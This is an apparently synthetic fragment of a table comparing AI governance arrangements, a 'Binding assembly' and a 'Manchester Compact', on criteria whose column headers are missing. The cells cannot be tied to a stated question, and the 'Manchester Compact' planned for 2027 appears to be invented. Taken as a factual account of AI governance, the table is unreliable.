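| Binding assembly | Yes, if citizens pick the topics | Yes | No, but members soon leave | Only if it decides on them | A later assembly can | None for frontier AI |
| Manchester Compact | Through governments | Not yet | Through elections, where they exist | Undecided | Undecided | Planned for 2027 |
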